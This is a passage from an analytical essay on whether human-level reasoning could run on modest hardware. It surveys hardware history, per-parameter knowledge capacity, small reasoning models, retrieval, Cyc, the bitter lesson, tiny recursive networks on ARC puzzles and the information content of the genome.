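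MIT FutureTech concludes that for most of its history, AI lacked efficient hardware more than ideas. Frank Rosenblatt built on the idea of an artificial neuron in 1957 and discussed networks with many layers by 1962. Researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, several times before it caught on in the 1980s. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr complained that slow computers kept neural networks small. MIT FutureTech argues that faster machines would also have brought the remaining ideas sooner, by showing which ones worked. It adds that the huge collections of text needed for training exist only because cheap computers put so many people online.

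This is a strong case that nobody could have built a modern language model much earlier, but a weaker one that nobody could have built a reasoning machine, because it covers only one method and McCarthy thought people would find a different one. It also covers only training, though running a model would have been hopeless too. ENIAC, whose working memory held only 20 numbers, would have needed about eleven months to write one token with a 7-billion-parameter model.

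### Whether large machines had to come first

If hardware requirements keep falling, human-level reasoning might eventually run on something like Yudkowsky's home computer of 1995. Such a machine ran at about 30 MIPS, roughly 2.4 million times slower than an RTX 4090. Methods that improved 3.2-fold a year would make up that difference in about 13 years, much sooner than the hundred or thousand years Yudkowsky had in mind.

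The trend is unlikely to continue steadily down to 30 MIPS. In chess, which has the longest record, playing strength collapses on very slow machines. For language models, the largest known savings in training are smaller on smaller computers. The trends also began with wasteful programs, and the first large savings were probably the easiest to find. These reasons don't prove that the hardware requirement is near its minimum.

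The record also fits the idea that people needed large machines to find the small programs. Stockfish's developers, for example, test a change by playing thousands of quick games, each about a minute long, on modern processors. By Hippke's figures, 1,000 such games would take about two and a half years on the 1995 Pentium if the program examined the same number of positions in each. A programmer in 1995 could have run Stockfish but could not have improved it this way. But shorter games would have made testing faster, and some of Stockfish's main search methods are older than Deep Blue, so in chess the large machines may have been more a convenience than a necessity.

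Language models depend on large machines more directly. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 40 percent fewer parameters. Its training took 3 percent as much computation, but it needed an already trained BERT to learn from. Developers also use models to write and filter the text from which smaller models learn. Gundlach and colleagues add that an invention that saves the most computation at large scale may look unimportant in a small experiment, so researchers without large computers could easily discard it.

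The history is not a fair test of what small machines can do, though, because researchers got faster computers every few years and had little reason to keep looking for methods suited to slow ones. If computers had stopped improving in 1995, people might by now have found much better programs for the machines of that year. For language models, the evidence still favors the view that large machines had to come first, since nearly every good small model learned from text or outputs that would not exist without many fast computers.

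## Experiments that separate reasoning from stored knowledge in small models

If a large language model uses most of its parameters to store facts, a machine that only had to reason could be far smaller. Researchers have measured how much factual knowledge a parameter can hold. They have also trained very small models to reason, and test scores show what those models still do badly.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

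Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up facts because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a real encyclopedia contains. Their program generated fictional people, chose the details of their lives at random and produced a short biography of each in ordinary English. The information in these biographies is easy to count because the details were chosen at random.

- Birth date: 67,200 possibilities = 16 bits.
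- Birth city, university, major and employer: 200, 300, 100 and 263 possibilities = 31 bits in all.
- Pronoun: 2 possibilities = 1 bit.
- Total: 48 bits a person, plus a few for the name.

They trained models from scratch on only these biographies, with up to 20 million people, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can learn the biographies of roughly 4 million people.

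The models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored 1 bit. In another test with 100 appearances, seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge. Rounding the trained parameters to 4 bits each reduced the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter.

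Storing facts takes memory but little arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models that use only 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. Models that use all their parameters stored only 1.3 times as much. Kimi K2.5 likewise uses only a small part of its trillion parameters at a time.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and calculated how much shorter a description of the strings became with the model's help. They counted the bits saved as bits memorized, which came to about 3.6 per parameter. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so this measures everything a model can hold, whereas the biographies also required the model to learn some English and connect each fact with a name. That may explain part of the difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter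 in a test with random labels, so the figure depends on the set-up.

A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold:

- At 0.8 bits each: 5.6 billion bits, or 0.7 GB.
- At 2 bits each: 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB.
- At 3.6 bits each: 25 billion bits, or 3.2 GB.

The middle figure is seven times Turing's estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. English Wikipedia is much longer, at 4.5 billion words. If each word takes six characters, including a space, and each character carries 1 bit, the full text comes to 27 billion bits, slightly more than the highest figure. But storing the facts should take fewer bits than storing the exact wording. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit within the middle figure.

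That belief implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, and it is a judgment rather than a measurement. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A person's knowledge may need far less room than either collection. At 2 bits each, 500 million parameters would hold the 10⁹ bits that Landauer estimated people remember in a lifetime.

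### Small models trained to reason

If facts take up most of a model, a small model should be able to match a large one at reasoning but not at recall. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the written reasoning of its much larger model R1, and the small model scored 22.7 percent on that year's AIME mathematics contest. Later that year VibeThinker-1.5B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Weibo, scored 74.4 percent on the same contest, so size had not limited the first model's score.

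*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which started from a small Alibaba mathematics model that scored 4.3 percent. The researchers first trained it to imitate many different solutions to each problem. It then practiced on problems with checkable answers, mostly those it solved about half the time, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. The extra training cost $7,800. In 2026 the researchers' company released VibeThinker-3B. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with others hundreds of times larger.

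| Model | Parameters | AIME mathematics | LiveCodeBench programming | GPQA Diamond science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation | 1.5 billion | 22.7 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 74.4 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 70.0 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

(All scores are percentages. The first three models took the 2025 AIME and an older set of programming problems, and the last two took the 2026 AIME and a newer set.)

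VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 at mathematics with less than a four-hundredth of the parameters, but scored 25 points lower in science. VibeThinker-3B shows the same pattern beside Kimi K2.5, with no loss in mathematics, 5 points in programming and 17 in science. (The distillation's science score is below the 25 percent that guessing would earn, so something other than ignorance probably lowered it.)

Extra thinking also helped much more with mathematics than with science. The Weibo researchers had VibeThinker-3B attempt each problem 32 times, check the main claims in its own solutions and choose the answer with the best support. This cut its error rate on the AIME by about half, from 5.7 to 2.9 percent. Its error rate in science fell only from 29.8 to 27.1 percent, as one would expect if many of those errors came from missing knowledge.

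Xu and colleagues conclude that training can compress reasoning into a small core, while broad knowledge needs many parameters. The science scores support this less than they appear to. GPQA questions require reasoning as well as facts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2 with only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker-3B. VibeThinker-3B was also developed from a model for writing code, a task for which chemistry is less useful. Some of the 17 points are therefore due to what the model was trained on rather than how much it could store.

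The mathematics scores can also fail to show a difference between the models, because a contest on which both get 94 percent is too easy to separate them. On OJBench, a harder set of programming problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6 and Kimi K2.5 scored 54.7. These problems require few facts about the world, so the larger model seems to reason better too, or at least to know more programming techniques.

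Even so, VibeThinker-1.5B needs little hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 0.75 GB. Its developers capped answers at 40,000 tokens, and generating that many takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, ignoring the extra work of handling long text. A Raspberry Pi 4B could do that in two and a half hours. The PDP-10 would have needed nearly four years, and its memory would have been far too small to hold the model.

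### The best models for a phone or a gaming card

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, is among the strongest models that fit on one gaming card. It takes up 55 GB at full precision, but Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, found that a 17 GB version with about 4 bits per parameter did as well on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computer work. The smaller version fits on an RTX 4090 with room for a long conversation.

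A 6.2 GB version with parameters rounded to about 1 bit did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and it did worse when it reasoned for longer. The rounding method may be to blame. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a model with the same number of parameters, based on the earlier Qwen3.6, that fits in 3.9 GB and runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. The company says it can still reason through many steps. By the counting argument, everything the model stores, including its skills, must fit in about 31 billion bits.

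Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on the combined index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis used in August. A larger model has a clearer lead on newer and harder tests. The table combines scores from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* and *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

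| Test | Qwen3.8 27B | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (AA-Omniscience) | 17.3 | 34 |
| Difficult expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | 15.3 | 29 |
| Software engineering (FrontierCode 2.0) | 14.9 | 25 |
| Computer work through typed commands (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 5.6 | 13 |
| Multi-step work in business software (AutomationBench) | 48.2 | 46 |

The smaller model recalls half as many facts, but it also does only about half as well on two of the harder tests and 60 percent as well on software engineering. If its only weakness were missing facts, the gap should be much smaller on software engineering, where it can read the program it is working on. The two companies trained their models differently, so size may not explain the whole gap.

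Comparing models from the same company is fairer. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested two Thinking Machines models, the earlier Inkling and Inkling Small, which has less than a third as many parameters. The smaller model was weaker mainly in knowledge. It recalled 31 percent of the facts, compared with 40 percent for Inkling, but scored within a point of Inkling on the overall index.

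Reasoning can improve a lot while recall barely changes. From Inkling Small to Inkling 2 Small, the score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 5 to 25 percent, while factual recall rose only from 32 to 34.

Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, a laptop model from November 2026, adds computation without more memory. It sends each token through half of its layers three times, reusing the same parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that it matches Qwen3.8 27B on the overall index with about a third of the computation. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) says the repeated layers let it reach answers in fewer tokens, but it wrote 38 percent more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B in Artificial Analysis' independent test. It still has 26 billion parameters, so the design saves more computation than memory.

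### Karpathy's cognitive core

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in the forum post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*). He discussed the idea that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to a summary by the consultancy Global Advisors, he thought a billion parameters or even fewer might be enough, and that the model would look up facts when it needed them.

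Karpathy thinks a poor memory may even help, because people can't memorize everything they read and so have to find patterns. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to replace those memories with general patterns. But a larger model will do the same if it has enough text, so this doesn't show that a smaller one would reason better.

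The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises two objections. A model may learn a technique through examples, so removing the examples could remove the technique too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad concepts that small models lack. He cites research at Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet".

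The VibeThinker results do not answer the first objection. Those models trained on a huge number of worked solutions in mathematics and programming, so they know a lot about both subjects. The results show that a model can solve contest problems without knowing much about anything else. A core that could reason about medicine or law might need a similar store of examples for each subject, and together these could far exceed what a billion parameters can hold.

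### Looking facts up

Older experiments show that a searchable collection of text can replace many parameters. In 2021 Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters that retrieves text from a database of 2 trillion tokens. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which is more than 20 times larger. In 2022 Izacard and colleagues tested Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model that searches for relevant passages before it answers. After training on 64 example questions, it answered 42 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, 3 percentage points more than a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

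A model that searches for facts still needs memory to store them outside its parameters. At about four characters a token, RETRO's database would take up 8 terabytes. A smaller collection might be enough for most purposes. The text of English Wikipedia, for example, is about 27 GB uncompressed and would fit on a phone. Reading a 1,300-token passage found by the search takes a 3-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10¹² operations, or only a tenth of a second on an RTX 4090 at full speed.

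A model that relies on search must also recognize when it doesn't know something. The small models of 2026 do this surprisingly well. Of the questions Qwen3.8 27B didn't answer correctly on the factual recall test, it gave wrong answers to 29 percent and declined to answer most of the rest. The figure was 27 percent for Inkling 2 Small, although it knew twice as many answers, and 61 percent for the older Inkling Small. Declining to answer when unsure therefore seems to depend more on training than on size.

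RETRO and Atlas are good evidence that search can replace stored facts, but their tests did not require long reasoning. They also do not answer Goedecke's objection, because a search engine can supply a fact much more easily than a sense of which fact matters. For example, a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may not think to search for it.

### Unfamiliar problems and long tasks

Small models can solve new problems of a familiar kind. Weibo researchers tested VibeThinker-3B on 32 problems from eight LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, with four attempts at each problem. It passed on 123 of the 128 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 passed on 116 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on all 128. This makes it unlikely that VibeThinker-3B had simply memorized answers, although 32 problems is a small sample. LeetCode problems also resemble one another, and the model had practiced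 on many like them.

Long tasks seem to be harder for small models. Qwen3.8 27B scores 79.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 5.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One possible reason, apart from any lack of stored knowledge, is that errors accumulate over many steps. If a large model gets 99.9 percent of its steps right and a small one 99 percent, and any mistake ruins the task, the small model's chance of success falls much faster as the task gets longer.

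- Ten steps: the large model succeeds 99 percent of the time and the small one 90 percent.
- A hundred steps: the large model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the small one 37 percent.

A difference that hardly shows in a short exam can therefore decide whether a model is useful for a day's work. Real tasks leave more room for error, because models can often correct their mistakes, and small models need little enough computing power to try many times. But repeated attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded, which is easier for a program with tests than for a wedding plan.

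Small models can do better than larger ones on some tasks with many steps. Qwen3.8 27B did slightly better than Inkling 2 Small on business software tasks, where the work probably follows more predictable procedures. The difference between the two kinds of task fits the idea that small models can carry out a known procedure but have more trouble devising a plan. These tests weren't designed to separate planning from knowledge, though, and a model that knows more about software may also plan better because it can foresee problems.

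### What small models owe to larger ones

Most small reasoning models were trained with help from stronger ones. For VibeThinker-3B, what the researchers call "strong teacher models" generated several solutions to each problem, a vote among the solutions decided each answer, and other models filtered out bad questions.

A small model's scores therefore show how little hardware can run a skill, but they don't show how little hardware could have discovered it. Karpathy also thinks large models are still needed. According to The Decoder, he expects each generation of models to write better training data for the next, until even a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could seem smart.

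VibeThinker-1.5B learned partly from its own attempts, so it is more than a copy of its teachers. Its training on top of Alibaba's original model used 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At full speed, that would be up to 1.4 × 10²² operations, about 100 million times as many as the model needs to write one of its longest answers. That total excludes the computation used to train the original model and generate the teachers' solutions.

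For Turing and McCarthy's question, a skill that a small model learned from a larger one may be good enough, since students who learn calculus from a teacher can still reason. But people also keep learning after the lessons end, and researchers have to work out things that no teacher knows. None of these scores shows that a 3-billion-parameter model could do that for long. A fairer test would be to train a small model without help from larger ones, as researchers have done with some tiny puzzle-solving networks.

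## Tests of whether rules and structure can replace data

Most small reasoning models learned from a huge number of worked examples, many of them written by larger models. Some researchers have hoped to avoid the need for so many examples by building good methods of reasoning into the program. A person who knows how to split a problem into parts, or to work backward from the goal, can use those methods on problems unlike any they have seen.

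A program can do a lot with a few methods because it can combine them. With 30 methods, it can follow 30⁵, or about 24 million, different five-step procedures, but it has to store only the 30 methods and some rules for choosing among them. If those rules are good enough to produce Turing's "brilliant" reasoner, the program needs neither a long search nor a large collection of examples.

### Minsky's many ways to think

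Marvin Minsky thought that no single method would be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2010 NOVA interview, he advised researchers to look for 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problems, then build "some kind of higher administrative device" to identify the kind of problem and choose a method. In his 2006 book *The Emotion Machine*, he used the term "critics" for the parts of the mind that detect a difficulty and trigger a switch to another way of thinking.

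*Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) gives the example of knowing what a number means. To check that there are five plates on a table, someone can count them, match them to five guests, or see them as a pair and a group of three. A person who loses count can switch to matching, but a program with only one method gets stuck when that method fails.

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s, chose each step by comparing the current state with the goal and looking up a method for reducing that kind of difference. Programs like this solved problems in ways their programmers had not anticipated. But they tended to get stuck, like a climber in the dark who always goes uphill and ends up on a small peak. Minsky wrote that nobody had found a completely general way to choose the best method, and that nobody expected to.

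Minsky's proposal still requires knowledge. In the NOVA interview he cited an estimate that an expert knows perhaps 20,000 fragments of knowledge or skill. If each fragment takes 100 characters to write down, and each character carries 1 bit, one field of expertise comes to 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes, which would fit on a 1980s floppy disk. The estimate leaves out common sense learned in childhood, such as knowing that you can pull something with a string but not push it. In 2010 Minsky knew of no machine that could answer a question that depended on such knowledge. Language models now can, but they learned that knowledge from enormous amounts of text.

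### Writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to give a machine common sense by hand. His team wrote down facts so obvious that textbooks leave them out, such as "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" (Lenat 1995).

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how such a program reasons. Suppose somebody sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether they are smiling. The program has rules such as these:

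- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
- Happy people smile.

It assumes that the parent is not smiling, combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the parent is probably smiling. The conclusion is only probable because each rule has exceptions.

A good rule can replace a great deal of data. A program would need about 100 million separate statements to record that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing. Lenat's team instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule: assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is a subtype of the other.

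General logical reasoning over tens of millions of statements is extremely slow, so Cyc's team added specialized reasoners, each of which is fast at one kind of question. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One answers questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking them up in a list of all such pairs of places, worked out in advance. A chain of 20 nested places has 19 direct links but 190 pairs, so storing every pair takes ten times the memory but avoids a search. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc could answer common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop and often produced hundred-step arguments in seconds.

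Cyc is probably the closest anyone has come to carrying out two old proposals. Its many reasoners resemble Minsky's collection of methods, and its scale is close to Turing's estimate for a thinking program written by hand. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, compared with the 3,000 person-years Turing estimated for a team of sixty. If it has 25 million statements of 50 bits each, it contains 1.25 billion bits, close to Turing's guess of 10⁹.

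The Cyc project did not produce a machine that reasons like a person. Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading and doing its own experiments, but this never happened. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's move into commercial use after 31 years. Its known commercial uses are much like those of conventional database and expert-system software. Cyc's developers never entered it in public benchmarks, so its reasoning ability is hard to judge.

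The psychologist Gary Marcus defends the goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, writing in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that this "still must be done". Cyc is strong evidence against encoding common sense by hand, but weak evidence that reasoning needs a large computer, because slow hardware does not seem to be what held it back. People could not write down enough of what they know, or perhaps could not do so in a form that a program could build on.

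### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, thinks efforts like this fail for a general reason. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he uses four cases to argue that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten programs with built-in human knowledge.

- **Chess:** Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.
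- **Go:** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge. Twenty years after Deep Blue, programs succeeded with large searches and by learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech:** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- **Vision:** Neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

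Sutton attributes this to researchers working as if their computers will never get faster. Building in knowledge helps at first, but within a few years computing becomes so cheap that search and learning work better. He thinks the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", so people should build in only methods that let a machine discover things for itself.

A week later, the roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successful programs also contain a lot of human design. Image networks, for example, have a built-in rule that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. This lets the network use the same filter everywhere, so a 3 by 3 filter takes only 9 parameters. Learning a separate filter for each position in a 256 by 256 picture would take about 590,000. Brooks also pointed out that human ingenuity has moved to choosing the network's design and preparing its training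 data.

Brooks seems right about this, and Sutton himself mentions that vision networks have some such rules built in. They disagree mainly about how much more to add. Language models don't clearly support either side. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton saying in 2025 that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Sutton has since cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

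The bitter lesson is a prediction about which research will succeed while computers keep getting cheaper, not an estimate of how little hardware reasoning needs. Sutton grants that if computing power stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. Chess supports this, since Stockfish 8 evaluated positions using rules that people had written and could have matched Kasparov on a 1997 home computer. Someone who had to make a 1995 computer reason would have good cause to rely on human knowledge, despite Sutton's advice.

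### A small network with two speeds

Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, reported that a better design could make up for a lack of data. Its paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes a network with 27 million parameters that learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. The network had no training on text and generated no chain of thought.

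The design imitates how parts of the brain work at different speeds. A fast part works on the details of the puzzle, and a slow part keeps something like a plan. In each cycle, the fast part updates its work twice under the current plan, and then the slow part revises the plan based on the result. The network gives an answer after two cycles and can then improve it for up to 16 rounds.

The best-known test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The network solved 40.3 percent of the public test puzzles in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. In other tests, it solved 55 percent of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles and found the shortest path through 74.5 percent of large mazes.

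Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect accuracy at Sudoku after training the network on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000, so more data still helped even with this design.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the network on puzzles that are not available online. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time to find out which parts accounted for its performance.

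- **Two speeds:** An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, came within about 5 percentage points.
- **Refinement:** Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score.
- **Altered copies:** The original training used 1,000 versions of each puzzle, with the grid rotated or flipped or the colors swapped. With 300 versions the score was almost as high, and with 30 it was within 4 points of the best.
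- **Other puzzles:** When the network trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, without 560 others, its score fell from 41 to 31 percent.

The two speeds therefore contributed little. Poggio Lab describes a similar result for Sudoku, where a network without the hierarchy did about as well. Repeated refinement mattered a lot. It is also a kind of structure, but a much simpler one than a model of the brain. The altered copies also build in a rule, because they teach the network that rotating a grid does not change the puzzle.

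The training on test puzzles matters more for the argument about reasoning. When the network solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a code number for the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned what the code number means from those examples during training, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training. ARC Prize needed about nine hours and $148.50 for 100 puzzles. A person looks at the examples and often sees the rule within a minute.

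### Seven million parameters

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, got better results with a smaller version of the design. The Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers. It keeps the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes in memory. It revises the notes six times and then the answer once, and does this three times in each of up to 16 rounds.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The ordinary network trained on the same examples without refinement.

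| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| The same without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

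Enlarging the network from two layers to four, with fewer repetitions to compensate, lowered the best Sudoku score from 87.4 to 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorize the few examples they have, but offers no theory of why repetition helps so much.

The version without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to compare different parts of its input, is best at Sudoku but cannot solve a single maze. The right structure therefore depends on the kind of puzzle, and here a person had to choose it, which is an example of Brooks's point that human ingenuity moves elsewhere.

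The model saves far more memory than computation. An ARC grid has up to 900 squares, and the network processes all of them each time it runs.

- One run: 7 million parameters × 900 squares × 2 operations = 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations.
- One attempt: 7 runs × 3 repetitions × 16 rounds = 336 runs, or 4.2 × 10¹² operations.
- One puzzle: 1,000 altered versions, followed by a vote = 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

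That is nearly three times what the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 would use on a math contest question. At 8 bits per parameter, the network would take up 7 megabytes and fit in the memory of a 286 computer. The 286 would need about a month for one attempt without the vote. Training the network on ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips, or up to 10²¹ operations. GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many parameters, but its training took only about 300 times as many operations.

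The figure of 7 million also excludes the codes that the model learns during training. Each altered version of each puzzle has its own code, a list of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, the codes total about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network itself. The model needs only one puzzle's codes at a time, but they hold much of what it has learned about that puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model solves nothing if it gets a blank or random code. Voting over 1,000 versions accounts for 10.75 percentage points of its score.

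Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC, an even smaller network, is a cleaner example of structure replacing data. It has only 76,000 parameters, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2025), and learns each puzzle from that puzzle's own examples, with no other training. It solved about 21 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than DeepSeek R1. Much of its knowledge came from Liao and Gu, who carefully designed the network around the symmetries of the puzzle grids.

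Several groups have built on the Tiny Recursive Model. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) replaces part of the network with a design that carries a running summary from one token to the next. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a version that can keep refining its answer for tens of thousands of steps, though it still solves only Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles.

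Large models have meanwhile moved far ahead on the harder ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 percent and a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports scores of 70 to 80 percent for the best large models, with the tiny networks still in single digits. Large models can also write programs and hold a conversation, whereas a tiny network trained on Sudoku cannot attempt a maze or a question in words. The tiny network also needs thousands of puzzles with checked answers, or altered copies of them, to learn from.

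These networks show that the right loop can replace a great deal of stored knowledge when a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but they provide very little evidence about problems that depend on knowing how people, diseases or kitchens work.

### How little a child reads

People are the best evidence that a reasoner can learn from much less data than language models use. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is over 100,000 times as many words. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model also learned dozens of languages and much law and medicine. But as Brooks pointed out, a child can learn many new ideas from only a few examples each.

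Children also learn by seeing and touching things. If LeCun's estimate of 10¹⁵ bytes by age four is right, they take in more data than any language model is trained on. However, children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason, so most of those bytes can't be essential.

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The organizers reported that the winning models did better than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, so the results show that models can learn grammar from far less text than developers normally use, but they don't show the same for reasoning. Many entrants ordered their training text from simple to difficult, but this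 mostly didn't help.

The winners also made up for some of the missing text by training on the same words many times. In the 2024 competition, models trained with more computation generally scored higher. Learning from less data may therefore take more computing power, as it does for the tiny puzzle networks.

In a more extreme case, deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a sign language came together in new schools in the 1980s and created one with its own grammar. They had no examples to learn the grammar from, so something in the human brain must supply much of the structure.

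### What fits in the genome

Whatever people are born with has to come mostly from their genes, which limits how large it can be.

- The whole genome: 3.1 billion letters × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes.
- The part that evolution has preserved, roughly a tenth: 620 million bits, or 78 megabytes.
- The share for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, even using the whole genome: 0.00006 bits.

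Genes therefore can't specify individual connections. They must contain more general instructions for how a brain grows and learns, and the same 78 megabytes also have to include the instructions for the liver and the skin.

A newborn can't have anything like Cyc built in. At 50 bits per statement, Cyc's 25 million statements would take up twice as much space as the preserved part of the genome, so people must learn most of their common sense. But the genome has plenty of room for Minsky's 20 or 30 methods, since one megabyte would hold 160,000 rules of 50 bits each. Its size is therefore compatible with either a single learning method or a large collection of special tricks.

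The program may still need a large computer, since the brain runs it on 100 billion neurons. It may also be hard for people to find. Karpathy made this second point in reply to Sutton, who wants machines to learn from experience as animals do. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thezvi summarizes the reply as saying that animals depend on evolution as an outer loop of learning. The genome is the compressed result of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and a child then learns from 100 million words as well.

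### Byrnes's simple core

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning method and start out nearly blank. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design, although our ancestors needed none of these on the savannah.

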